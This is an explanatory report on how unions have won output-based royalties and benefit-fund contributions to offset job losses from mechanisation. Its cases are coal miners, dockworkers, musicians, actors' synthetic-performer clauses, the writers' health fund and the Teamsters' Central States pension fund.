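The health plans ran deficits from fiscal 1987 that added up to about $115 million by the end of 1991, according to *Coal Industry Retirees' Health Benefits* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some retirees lost their cover. Homer Eckley, who had worked 33 years in the mines, told a hearing printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Coal Commission Report on Health Benefits of Retired Coal Miners* (1992) that his company cut off his health care in January 1988, in the middle of radiation treatment for cancer. It took him almost two years to get cover from the fund.

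Congress responded with the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992 (the Coal Act). It merged the health plans into one Combined Fund and charged companies that had signed the union's agreements, some of them decades earlier. The government assigned each retiree to a former employer that had signed in 1978 or later or, if there was none, to the earlier signatory he had worked for longest. Many retirees had no surviving employer. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, the companies shared the cost of these "orphans" in proportion to their own retirees, so a company with 2% of the assigned retirees also paid for 2% of the orphans. Contributions now depended on a company's past workforce instead of its current coal output, so it could not reduce them by buying machines or closing mines.

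Eastern Enterprises had left the coal industry in 1965, but the government billed it for more than 1,000 retired miners. Eastern sued, and five of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in its favour, though they disagreed on the reason. The four dissenters thought the charge fair because Eastern had profited from these men's work and had helped lead them to expect care for life. By mid-1994, about 150 other companies had already stopped contributing to the fund, which had 101,816 beneficiaries, according to GAO's *UMWA's Combined Fund Finances* (1994).

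The pension plan remained separate, and its base kept shrinking. American coal mining moved towards the open pits of Wyoming, and by 2014 only about 20,000 of the country's 60,000 coal miners belonged to the union, which was responsible for benefits to 40,000 retired miners and 50,000 spouses and dependants. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Retired United Mine Workers of America Members* reported a projection that the pension plan would run out of money in 2022 or 2023. Coal company bankruptcies in 2018 and 2019 threatened the health care of more miners, according to Coal Age's *US Senators Introduce Bill to Protect Health Care and Pension Benefits* (2019).

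Congress passed the Bipartisan American Miners Act in December 2019, about 15 months before it rescued other multiemployer plans. The law pays federal money into the miners' pension plan every year, within a limit that also covers their health plans and some mine clean-up. To stop employers from leaving the whole cost to taxpayers, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* (2019) made the payments depend on employers keeping up their contribution rates.

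Opponents and supporters of the rescue disagreed about what the government had promised in 1946. The UMWA holds that the Krug agreement committed the United States to the miners' retirement benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago* argues that the agreement covered only the months when the government ran the mines, and quotes Lewis saying so in a newsreel. Heritage has the better case on the agreement's wording. The supporters' argument rests more on the decades that followed, when miners worked in the belief that the benefits were safe.

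### Judgements of Lewis's bargain

Southern Exposure faults Lewis for tying health care to an industry prone to booms and slumps. It adds that the machines he accepted made the remaining jobs dustier and more dangerous, and that his commitment to labour peace limited the fund's work on occupational disease. The miners had no say in the sale of their hospitals.

Senator John D. Rockefeller IV of West Virginia, who chaired the 1991 hearing, defended the exchange. He said that the miners knew machines would eliminate many jobs but thought secure benefits were worth it, and that "for a while the deal worked". The historians whom Breyer cites, including Ivana Krajcinovic and Curtis Seltzer, support his account that jobs were traded for benefits, though that does not settle whether the trade was good. Even Gesell credited the fund with a "pioneer role" in welfare for a poor part of the workforce.

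Coal prices partly support the defenders' view. A ton of coal cost $4.84 in 1950 and $4.99 in 1969, while consumer prices rose by about half. Power stations kept buying coal at that price, and by 1970 they burned 65% of the coal used in the country. If the union had blocked the machines, it might have kept more miners for a few years, but it would probably have lost much of the tonnage that paid for the fund.

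The treatment of the men laid off in the 1950s is harder to defend, because a modest increase in the royalty could have made it less harsh. Restoring the $100 pension in 1961 would have cost about $21 million a year, if there were as many pensioners then as in 1968. With the royalty paid on three quarters of the coal, that is 7 cents a ton, or 1.5% of the price. But the increase would also have raised the advantage of a mine that paid no royalty from 40 cents a ton to 47.

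## Dockworkers: payments in exchange for containers and cranes

Until the 1950s, dockworkers loaded most ships by hand, one sack or crate at a time. A shipping container is a steel box that warehouse workers pack and a crane lifts aboard whole, so a container port needs far fewer dockworkers per ton. American dockworkers have two main unions, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the West Coast and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) on the East and Gulf coasts. From 1960, both unions received payments in return for accepting new methods of work. Employers have paid much of that money per ton of cargo, as mine operators did per ton of coal.

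### The West Coast agreement of 1960

West Coast dockworkers had rules that capped the weight of each load, set the size of gangs and sometimes made men handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960 the ILWU gave up most of these rules. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The minimum gang for general cargo became eight men, plus a gang boss in some ports, with two to four more when they moved cargo by hand. If the two sides disagreed on the crew for a new method, the employer could decide its size until the grievance procedure settled the matter. The union could still object to a "speed-up", an onerous workload on an individual, but higher output from machines did not count as one.

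In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that union and employer trustees ran together. With $1.5 million already collected, the total came to $29 million. The yearly payment equaled about 19 cents for each hour dockworkers were paid in 1962.

When new methods cut a man's work below an agreed number of hours a week, part of the fund made up the difference at the current wage, but not when hours fell because of slack trade. The rest paid for other benefits, including pensions for men who retired early, in amounts set by the union. The union and the employers could jointly make early retirement compulsory, which let the workforce shrink without layoffs. Only men who were already fully registered qualified, so casual workers and later recruits got nothing. If the money ran short, all benefits would fall by the same proportion.

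The fund received the same sum whether cargo doubled or halved, so this was not an output levy like the miners'. The Pacific Maritime Association collected the money from its members by the ton from January 1961, according to its *2024 PMA Annual Report* (2024), but this determined only how the companies divided the bill.

The plan ended in June 1971. A Pay Guarantee Plan, also funded mainly by tonnage, soon replaced it and still exists. It guarantees the most senior class of longshore workers the income from a 40-hour week, or $2,194 to $2,426 from June 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association. To qualify, they must have worked at least half the average hours available in their port and accept any offered work for which they are qualified.

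Since 1984 the employers have paid for benefits through charges on hours and cargo. They divide the cost of benefits by a fixed number of hours and charge each company that rate for every hour it pays. If actual hours fall below the fixed number, a charge on cargo covers the gap. Suppose benefits cost $248 million and the fixed number is 24.8 million hours. The rate is then $10 an hour, and if companies pay for only 20 million hours, the cargo charge covers the other $48 million.

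The employers first proposed 26.0 million hours, the total paid in 1962, so charges on cargo would in effect have paid for the work lost since then. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Annual Report 2013* (2013), some members thought this moved too much of the cost onto tonnage, and the association settled on 24.8 million. Actual hours were only approaching that number by early 1999.

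Containers had barely reached the West Coast in 1960. In 2012 its ports handled the equivalent of 20.2 million twenty-foot containers with 13,774 registered workers, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2012*. Benefits cost the employers $1.29 billion that year, almost as much as the $1.37 billion they paid in wages. The ILWU has since repeated the 1960 exchange, accepting new technology from 2002 and automation from 2008 in return for higher pay, higher pensions and workforce guarantees, according to the association's *Contract Highlights*.

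### Container royalties on the East and Gulf coasts

On the other two coasts, the payment depends on the cargo. Shipping lines pay a container royalty on each ton that arrives or leaves in a container, unless ILA members packed or unpacked the container. They pay once, at the first port where ILA members handle it. The rates below come from the *Master Contract* (2026) between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the shipping lines and port employers.

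| Charge | Dollars per ton | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | 1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Second royalty (1971) | 1.00 | Health care |
| Third royalty (1977) | 1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Fourth royalty | 1.50 | Health care |
| Fifth royalty | 0.85 | Local health, holiday and vacation funds |
| Container station charge | 0.25 | Training, and subsidies for packing containers with ILA labour |
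| Total | 5.60 | |

A container with 10 tons of cargo therefore costs the shipping line $56, of which $20 goes towards cash payments to dockworkers. Each port divides its share among its eligible workers, so a busy port with a small workforce pays more per worker. In Savannah the payment rose from $6,028 a worker in 1996 to nearly $36,000 in 2011, according to Supply Chain Digest. The trade publication attributes the general rise in payments to more tonnage and fewer members. The average across the 14 ports in 2011 was about $15,500.

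The workforce is no longer shrinking. USMX's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) shows that tonnage under the contract rose 42% between 2014 and 2024, while hours worked rose 43%. Over that decade, the royalty added to dockworkers' income rather than making up for lost hours.

Part of a royalty can also go to the union. According to *Master Contract Negotiations 2012-2013* (Adam 2013), a presentation by the employers' chairman, the ILA's national office received 10% of the cash payments, or $21 million in 2011. Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act would forbid employers to pay a union such money directly, but a union can collect dues on cash royalties because they count as extra wages.

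Funding for dockworkers' health care now depends more on cargo than on hours worked. The ILA's national health plan, which covers more than 80,000 people, receives $5 for each hour and $2.50 for each ton of cargo. At 2024 volumes, cargo would bring in about $449 million and hours about $246 million if the full rate applied to every ton. If automation cut hours by a fifth without reducing cargo, the plan's contributions would fall by about 7%. Retirement savings have less protection, because employers pay those contributions by the hour and the fifth royalty fund's rules exclude pension plans.

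### Guaranteed annual income

In the port of New York, the ILA also won a guaranteed annual income in the 1960s in exchange for smaller gangs. Employers guaranteed eligible men pay for 1,600 hours a year and later for 2,080, or 40 hours a week all year. A man who found only 1,200 hours of work under the later guarantee received pay for another 880.

Such a guarantee costs more as work disappears, while a charge on hours worked brings in less. New York's employers now charge for containers as well. In March 2025 they cut one of these local charges, on certain containers that travel up to 260 miles, from $89 to $79, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *NYSA-ILA Assessment Agreement* (2025).

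State law also protected men who were living on the guarantee. New York's port regulator can remove dockworkers from the register if they work too few days, but under the New York State Senate's *Section 534-K* it must count guaranteed pay as actual work. In 1960 the miners' fund, by contrast, ended medical cover a year after a man's last regular job.

### The strike of 2024 and the contract to 2030

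The employers tried to end or cap the royalty in 2012. They argued that it had begun as compensation for containers and become an entitlement "with no basis for continuation", while the ILA called it an integral part of members' pay. After federal mediation, the two sides limited the cash payments to the 2011 total of $211 million, plus $14 million for administration, and agreed to split any surplus equally. Under the next contract, the union's side received the first $15 million of the surplus, later $19 million, plus half of the rest, according to the ILA's *Master Contract* (2020).

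ILA members went on strike on October 1, 2024, for the first time in nearly fifty years. They returned after three days with a 62% pay rise over six years, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The union and the employers then negotiated over automation until January, and nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The contract bans fully automated terminals, fully automated container-handling equipment and remotely operated cranes for loading ships. Employers may install more semi-automated cranes to stack containers in the yard, and workers may operate these remotely. Each new yard crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Local negotiators set the crews for periods when it serves only ships. In January, a source told Fortune (2025) that ports would have to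 hire new workers whenever they brought in new technology, but the signed terms guarantee operators for cranes and leave most other staffing to negotiation.

The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protection against automation" in the union's announcement, *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year*. The claim is accurate for full automation but too strong for semi-automated equipment. The previous contract barred such equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers. Under the new one, local talks last up to 120 days, a joint committee then has 30 days, and an arbitrator decides any remaining disputes. The union can therefore delay a new yard crane, but it can no longer block one by refusing to agree. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.

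The contract also ended the cap on the royalty. Each port's workers now receive all the cash royalties that the port collects, minus expenses. At 2024 tonnage the two cash royalties would raise up to $360 million a year. Under the old formula the employers would have kept about $58 million of that. The contract covers 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, so the employers' share would have been roughly $2,400 per worker. The fifth royalty rose from 70 to 85 cents a ton.

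### Why the payments lasted

Dockworkers have kept an income based on output for more than sixty years partly because shippers have few ways to move cargo without them. The contract covers 14 ports, and the employers' chairman estimated in 2013 that his member lines carried almost 95% of the container cargo on the East and Gulf coasts. The coal fund, by comparison, collected on about three quarters of the country's coal in 1968. The ILA also fights over individual terminals. When the fruit company Del Monte moved from Philadelphia to a non-ILA terminal in New Jersey in 2009, Philadelphia members shut down the port of New York and New Jersey for two days.

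The charge is also tiny compared with the value of the goods. At $5.60 a ton, it would raise about $1 billion on a full year's cargo in 2024. The trade passing through these ports is worth more than $2.1 billion a day, according to John Drake of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that urged the government to prevent the strike. On those figures, the charge is little more than 0.1% of the value of the cargo, while the coal royalty in 1960 was more than 8% of the price of coal. A shipping line therefore gains little by avoiding the charge and loses a great deal in a strike. The lines could also afford to settle in 2024, when analysts expected the publicly traded ones to earn $16.8 billion, according to S&P Global.

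Control of hiring strengthens the union's position, because employers that recruit partly through the union cannot easily build a separate workforce. Under one New York arrangement, half of all new dockworkers came from the ILA, according to AJOT's *Port of NY/NJ to increase number and efficiency of dock workers*. Limits on entry also mean fewer people share the royalty, which helps explain the payments in Savannah.

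### Productivity and who shares the money

Critics say that this control makes American ports less efficient. City Journal describes the ILA's power over the Atlantic and Gulf ports as near-total and quotes Daggett's threat before the strike to "cripple" the wider economy. The employers' figures give the critics some support, because the ports handled about 3.7 tons per hour worked in both 2014 and 2024. This measure is rough, since the hours include work on non-container cargo, and it does not measure how much better automated ports would have done.

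The ILA has responded by offering more output from the existing workforce. Under the New York arrangement, gangs had to raise their productivity by one container move an hour each year, and workers who fell short could lose hours or their place in the rotation.

The other objection concerns pay. About a third of New York's dockworkers earned $200,000 or more in 2019-2020, according to the port's regulator, while Fortune (2024) reported a top basic wage of about $81,000 a year. Daggett replied that the higher-paid men work up to 100 hours a week. Long hours explain high overtime earnings but not the royalty, which pays some members far more than others because of the port they work in.

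The employers had a point in 2012 that the royalty no longer compensates the workers who lost their jobs to containers, since it goes only to those who still work on the docks. But taking $15,500 from the average worker without raising wages would have been a large pay cut, and the union had the power to refuse it.

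## Musicians, actors and writers: charging for recorded and synthetic performance

In the 1940s American musicians won a charge that required record companies to pay a small sum on each record they sold. The money was used to hire musicians to play live, including many who had never made a record, whereas the container royalty goes to dockworkers who still have jobs. In 2025 the American actors' union won a related charge on AI-generated actors in advertisements, but that money goes to pension and health funds.

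### The recording ban of 1942

In the 1920s and 1930s musicians lost many jobs in cinemas and at radio stations as sound films and records replaced live players. The Depression also reduced spending on entertainment, so recordings were not the only cause. According to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers, but not players, rights in mechanical reproductions of their music. If players wanted a share of record sales, their union had to bargain for it.

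In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), under its president James Petrillo, stopped its members from recording. The record companies had stockpiled master discs, and they tried to record in Cuba and Mexico without much success. Radio stations ran short of new records and hired more live musicians. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another year because their parent companies, RCA and CBS, also ran radio networks and feared that the royalty the union wanted would spread to radio. They gave in after Petrillo rejected President Roosevelt's appeal to end the strike.

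The federal judge Gignoux (1959), in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, put the royalty at about 1% of the suggested retail price, while the fund's history gives 2.5% of the companies' gross sales. The two figures would match if the companies received about 40% of the suggested retail price. At the judge's rate, the royalty on a record priced under a dollar was less than a cent.

The union alone controlled the money. It collected about $4.5 million in all, divided it among its 700 local branches in proportion to their membership, and used it to pay musicians for free public concerts. A small-town branch whose members had never recorded received as much per member as the branch in New York.

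### An independent trustee

Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act made this arrangement illegal in 1947 by barring employers from paying money to a union. The record companies stopped paying at the end of that year. The next day the musicians began a second recording ban, which lasted until December 1948.

A joint trust like the miners' would probably not have solved the problem, because it can benefit only the paying companies' employees and their families, and most of the musicians at the free concerts did not work for a record company. The AFM instead drafted a plan in which the record companies would choose a single trustee who represented nobody in the industry. The companies agreed to consider it only if their own lawyers, the Justice Department and a leading Republican approved. Senator Taft approved it on the day he received it.

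The first trustee was Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer whose only experience of labour relations was on the employers' side. He had to spend the money on free concerts in the public interest, pay union rates, and hire musicians without regard to union membership. The Secretary of Labor would appoint his successors.

Record company shareholders sued to stop the payments. Both sides agreed that the fund fit none of the exceptions in Section 302, so the case depended on whether Rosenbaum was a "representative of employees". Gignoux ruled that he was not, and the payments continued. An employer can therefore pay for work outside its own workforce if the union gives up control of the money.

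The union did keep some influence. Rosenbaum had asked the Red Cross, the Rotary Clubs and other organisations to suggest concerts, but none would, so the union's branches proposed them and he accepted or rejected each one. He then posted a cheque to every player.

In its first ten years the fund received more than $23 million and paid out nearly $16 million, in 1.35 million payments for 147,000 performances. Payments averaged about $12, so the fund gave many musicians a little extra work but could hardly replace a lost job in a theatre orchestra.

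*Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, argues that most of the fund's recipients earned their living outside music, and that musicians in the big cities widely believed Petrillo used the money to get himself re-elected. It adds that recording musicians spent a third of the 1940s on strike. Only they could stop the supply of new records, so they bore most of the cost of the two bans, while the royalty went to others. The union could reply that other musicians had lost work to those records. Later musicians' funds, which the Music Performance Trust Fund counts as its descendants, do pay pensions and a share of continuing sales to the people who play on recordings.

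### When people stopped buying records

The Music Performance Fund received $270,000 in its first year, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. By the early 1980s it received more than $20 million a year, which helped put on 55,000 free performances, according to The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*. The fund's income grew with sales of records, regardless of how many musicians made them.

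Then listeners moved to downloads, but the contract required payments only on discs and tapes. CBS News' *Steep Drop In CD Sales Hurts New York-Based Music Performance Fund* (2011) reported that the fund earned a few pennies on each CD or vinyl record and nothing on a download. American sales of CDs, cassettes and LPs fell by almost three quarters between 2000 and 2010, and the fund's trustee warned that it might have to close.

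Dan Beck, the fund's trustee, says a new agreement gave it income from streaming shortly before its 70th anniversary in 2018. Grants have since recovered to over $4.8 million a year, double the level of two years earlier, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025). That is less than a quarter of the fund's yearly income in the early 1980s, before adjusting for inflation. The following year was similar, with 4,728 performances, according to the fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

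The miners' fund lost royalties when coal came from mines outside the contract, whereas the musicians' fund lost them because its contract defined the product too narrowly, even though the same companies were still selling the same music. A union bargaining over AI today has the musicians' difficulty, since it has to describe a product that may look different in ten years.

### Synthetic performers in advertisements

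SAG-AFTRA represents American film, television and radio performers. Its contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, covers television and online advertisements from April 2025 to March 2028. The union valued this contract and a parallel one for audio advertisements at a combined $218.4 million in new earnings and benefit contributions over three years.

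The memorandum of agreement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) sets terms for digital replicas. A digital replica is a program made from a real performer's voice, image or performance that can generate new performances. The performer has to consent and earns 1.5 session fees for each advertisement. A session fee is normally the pay for making the advertisement. The performer also receives the usual use fees for showing the advertisement, towards which the advertiser may count one session fee, and holding fees for keeping it available between runs. Pension and health contributions are due on all these payments.

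A synthetic performer clearly appears to be human but is not recognisable as any particular person, has no human voice behind it, and is not a digital replica. Advertisers may not use one "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser who breaks this rule must contribute the full equivalent of a human performer's pay, including use and holding fees, to the union's health and pension plans.

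An advertiser may use a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal performer on camera. Within 30 days of the first showing, it must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic role, plus pension and health contributions. The sentence of the contract that requires the session fees does not name their recipient. But the contract also requires the benefit plans to report to the union the payment "made to the benefit plans" for each synthetic performer, and SAG-AFTRA's summary for members describes the whole sum as a contribution to those plans. Neither actors nor the union receive any of it, and Section 302 would forbid paying it to the union.

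The amount is less clear. The advertiser must pay "1.5 session fees and contributions", and the contract bases the contributions on those fees "and, where applicable", on the use and holding fees that a human would have earned. This could mean that the advertiser pays the session fees and only the contributions on the use and holding fees, or that it also pays the use and holding fees themselves. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), written by the advertisers' own lawyers, uses almost the same words as the contract, so it does not settle which reading is right.

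### One role in dollars

Suppose an advertiser hires one actor on camera, fills a second role with a synthetic performer, and runs the advertisement on streaming services for a year. From April 2026, the minimum session fee is $855.20, a year of streaming costs at least $10,000, and the contribution rate is 23.5%, according to a rate sheet from the advertising services company XR. The table shows the cost of the second role, excluding holding fees and any crediting of one fee against another.

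| | Human actor | Synthetic, narrow reading | Synthetic, wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the actor | $10,855 | $0 | $0 |
| Paid to the benefit funds | $2,551 | $3,934 | $13,934 |
| Total cost to the advertiser | $13,406 | $3,934 | $13,934 |

On the narrow reading, the $3,934 consists of $1,283 in session fees and $2,651 in contributions. About 5% of the contributions go to three small industry funds and the rest to the pension and health plans. Advertisers who let the Joint Policy Committee bargain for them pay a lower contribution rate of 19.95% until March 2028, which saves them about $400 in this example.

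The narrow reading seems more likely, because on the wide one an advertiser who broke the rule against saving money would owe $10,855, the equivalent of a human's pay, while one who obeyed it would owe $13,934. The wide reading would make sense only if the penalty came on top of the ordinary payment.

If the narrow reading is right, a synthetic performer costs less than a third as much as a human one, and the main deterrent to advertisers is the rule against using synthetic performers to save money. To enforce it, the union would have to show that saving money was a main or material reason, and an advertiser can usually name an artistic reason too. A digital replica of a real performer costs more than three times as much as a synthetic performer, so advertisers also have a reason to choose the synthetic one.

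On either reading, the benefit funds receive more from a synthetic performer than from a human one. The actor who would have had the role loses $10,855 and the earnings that would have counted towards a pension, and the union loses its dues on that sum. The clause therefore protects the plans better than it protects actors. Under the dockworkers' contract, by contrast, workers receive part of the container royalty in cash.

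The contract sets no price for an advertisement with only synthetic performers. The advertiser and the union must negotiate over "the amount of the contribution, if any", so the contribution could be zero. The union's summary for members leaves out the words "if any". An advertisement with synthetic faces and a human narrator is harder to classify, because it has no human on camera but is not wholly synthetic. The union's summary puts it in the category for negotiation.

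The clause is weakest as a source of income when an advertiser replaces all the actors. An advertiser who replaces one actor out of two owes a fixed sum, but one who replaces both owes whatever the union can obtain. The union has some leverage, because the contract allows synthetic performers without human principals only under this exception. Still, payments are hardest to predict from the advertisers who have the most to save by replacing people.

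### The "Tilly tax" and the film contract of 2026

The union was widely expected to ask for a similar payment in its 2026 contract with the film and television studios. People in the industry called it the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress that had alarmed many performers the year before. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund the amount a union member would have earned in the role. Unlike the automation taxes that governments have considered, this would have been a private charge in a union contract.

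The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap for *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios, which dislike writing contract terms for technology they have not yet used. A similar disagreement over AI had contributed to the actors' strike of 2023. The union has good reason to set a price before any production depends on the technology, but the studios see the lack of use as a reason to wait.

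The new contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, limits the use of synthetic performers through a test instead of a price. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. They must also show that it adds this value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. This closes the gap that makes a synthetic face cheaper than a replica under the advertising contract, because studios cannot justify a synthetic performer by showing only that a human could not do the scene.

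A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The previous contract already required notice and bargaining, so the main additions are the test, the schedule and stronger remedies. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and believes the delay and risk will discourage most producers. He argues that the uncertainty is "itself a deterrent", because a studio cannot know what an arbitrator will decide. The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman sees an advantage in settling real cases as they arise, and thinks they could provide a basis for firmer rules in the next contract.

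The contract does not define "significant additional value", and TheWrap agreed that the phrase is very subjective. This uncertainty also works against the union, because if an arbitrator accepted a modest creative reason, the next producer would have an easier case. A one-month delay matters little to a studio that plans a film a year ahead. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that many members fear AI will take jobs from working-class actors.

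SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract in June 2026 by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Because so few voted, the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms.

The advertising contract brings money into the benefit funds each time an advertiser replaces a performer. Under the film contract, a synthetic performer brings in money only if the union bargains for it or wins damages. If the test works, studios will keep hiring actors and contributions on their pay will continue, but no fixed payment replaces those contributions if it fails.

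The film contract does add money to the pension plans through ordinary employer contributions. SAG and AFTRA merged in 2012 but kept separate plans, which left many members with earnings split between the two, as Screen Daily notes. The plans are due to merge by January 2028, and the studios will add one percentage point to their contribution rate. RedShark News describes some of the pension changes as contested. The extra point is calculated on performers' pay, so it raises less money when studios hire fewer people. If studios paid 20% of performers' pay into the plans, raising the rate to 21% would make up for a fall of about 5% in total pay.

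### The writers' health fund

Contributions to the Writers Guild of America's health fund have fallen behind its costs. Film and television companies pay a percentage of writers' earnings into the fund. Their contributions fell 9% between 2022 and 2025, from $241.1 million to $219.8 million, according to TheWrap's *WGA's Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage as First Post-Strike Contract Talks*. The fund's costs rose from $172 million in 2020 to $281.7 million in 2025.

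The writers' health fund has a shortfall because studios made fewer films and programmes, which left fewer writers with work, and because American health care became more expensive. AI did not cause it. Rising costs were the larger problem, since the fund spent about $62 million more than it received in contributions in 2025 and would still have been about $41 million short if contributions had stayed at their 2022 level. According to the Writers Guild of America, the cost of care within the plan's network has risen 13% a year since 2019.

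The fund's rules made the drop in work more expensive. Writers who earned enough in good years collected points, which they could use to keep their health cover between jobs. When work became scarce, the fund therefore received less money and paid for more people who were not contributing. The miners' trustees had faced the same choice in 1960 and cut off the men who had lost their jobs. The writers' rule was more generous, but it drew down the reserves, which fell by $122 million in two years, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*.

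The guild's 2026 contract should bring the fund at least $321 million over four years. The companies will supply $280 million of this in new contributions, and most of the rest will come from the guild's parental leave fund, which had collected far more than it needed. The contribution rate for health care rises from 13% of earnings to 16.25%, and then to 16.75% in the second year.

The contract also raises the caps on the earnings on which companies pay contributions. Companies had paid on only the first $250,000 of a writer's fee for a film script, and this limit will rise to $400,000 by May 2028. They used to contribute $32,500 on a $1 million script fee and will then contribute $67,000. The guild estimates that four percentage points of the old 13% rate produced $64 million a year, which implies covered earnings of about $1.6 billion a year. At that level, the higher rate would provide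 roughly $200 million of the companies' new money, and the higher caps would provide most of the rest.

Writers have paid for part of the fund, since those four points came from pay rises that the guild had diverted to health care in earlier contracts. Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, also wanted companies to contribute on the residuals (payments for reuse) that writers earn from feature films, as they already do for television. That would have widened the contribution base without raising the rate.

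The new money alone would not have covered the shortfall for long. Spread evenly over four years, $321 million is about $80 million a year, $18 million more than the 2025 shortfall, but costs had been growing by about 10%, or some $28 million, a year. The guild therefore also agreed to benefit cuts. From 2027 the main plan will charge writers premiums of $75 to $200 a month, where single writers had paid nothing. The annual limit on what a writer pays for in-network care will rise from $1,000 to $2,500, and extended cover between jobs will be harder to earn and use more points.

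The yearly earnings that qualify a writer for cover rise in July 2027, from $46,759 to $53,773. Even at the new threshold, a writer will bring in only about $9,000 in contributions. The average cost of cover is nearly $25,000, judging by the guild's estimate that a writer had to earn almost $190,000 for contributions at the old rate to cover it. The fund depends on well-paid writers to subsidise the others, so losing a few highly paid jobs would damage its finances more than losing the same number near the threshold.

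The repair still depends entirely on writers' earnings or on savings from them, so it would help little if studios used AI to write scripts with far fewer people. The guild sought a payment for the use of writers' scripts to train AI models. The studios refused to set one, arguing that none of them was about to make a deal for such use. Disney had signed an agreement with OpenAI in December 2025, but the partnership ended when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. Under the contract, a company must tell the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild may ask to discuss payment.

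The studios also obtained a longer contract. Hollywood's writers had bargained every three years since the 1940s, and before the talks Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, co-chair of the guild's negotiating committee, called a longer gap "exactly the wrong lesson" to draw from the 2023 strike. The guild accepted four years partly because of the health money, and its contract now runs until May 2030.

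## Truck drivers: a pension fund with few active members left

The Central States Pension Fund serves members of the Teamsters union in trucking and related trades. Between 1982 and 2016 it lost 81% of its active members, the workers for whom employers still contribute. After Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, non-union companies took much of the freight and hundreds of unionised ones went bankrupt. Automation was not the main cause of the decline, but the fund is still a useful guide to what automation might do, because employers stop contributing when a driver's job ends, whether a cheaper rival or a machine has taken the work.

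### How a multiemployer plan works

In a multiemployer plan, the union and the employers bargain over the contribution, and trustees from both sides decide what pension it will fund. Central States started in 1955 with contributions of 5 cents an hour, or $2 a week, according to its executive director, Thomas Nyhan (2025), in *Summit 2025 Pension Fund Update*.

The employers in such a plan share the risk. If a firm closes, the fund still owes its workers their pensions, and the other firms' contributions and the fund's investments must cover whatever the firm had not paid. This works as long as only a few firms fail at a time. But the employers in a plan usually belong to one industry (GAO, *Central States Pension Fund*, 2018), so a change in that industry can hurt most of them at once.

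The obligation can last for decades after the contributions end. The fund's oldest pensioner, who was 109 in 2025, retired from the supermarket chain Kroger in 1980 after nine years of contributions. He had since received 540 monthly payments totaling $363,285.

Since 1980, an employer that leaves an underfunded plan has had to pay withdrawal liability, a share of the gap between what the plan owes and what it has. Suppose a plan owes $10 billion and has $7 billion, and an employer that made a tenth of the contributions leaves. In a simple version of the rule, the employer owes a tenth of the gap, or $300 million. It usually pays in yearly instalments based on its past contributions, for at most 20 years. If it used to contribute $12 million a year, it pays $240 million over 20 years, and the remaining employers must cover the other $60 million.

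Bankrupt employers often pay much less than they owe. GAO reports that two large employers that left Central States between 2001 and 2003 failed to pay $290 million of the $403 million they owed. The rule can also discourage new employers from joining, because they may later have to pay for the workers of firms that have disappeared.

Withdrawal liability would offer little protection against gradual automation. The 1980 law treats a lasting drop of 70% in an employer's contribution hours as a partial withdrawal. An employer that replaced half its drivers with machines would usually owe nothing extra, although the fund would lose half of that employer's contributions.

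### Fewer drivers for each pension

The table uses GAO's year-end counts. Inactive members are all those no longer in covered work, including surviving family members.

| Year | Active members | Inactive members | Active per 100 inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 322,960 | 143,880 | 224 |
| 1990 | 249,235 | 221,300 | 113 |
| 2000 | 191,736 | 273,208 | 70 |
| 2006 | 154,926 | 296,699 | 52 |
| 2007 | 106,169 | 333,786 | 32 |
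| 2016 | 62,162 | 322,759 | 19 |

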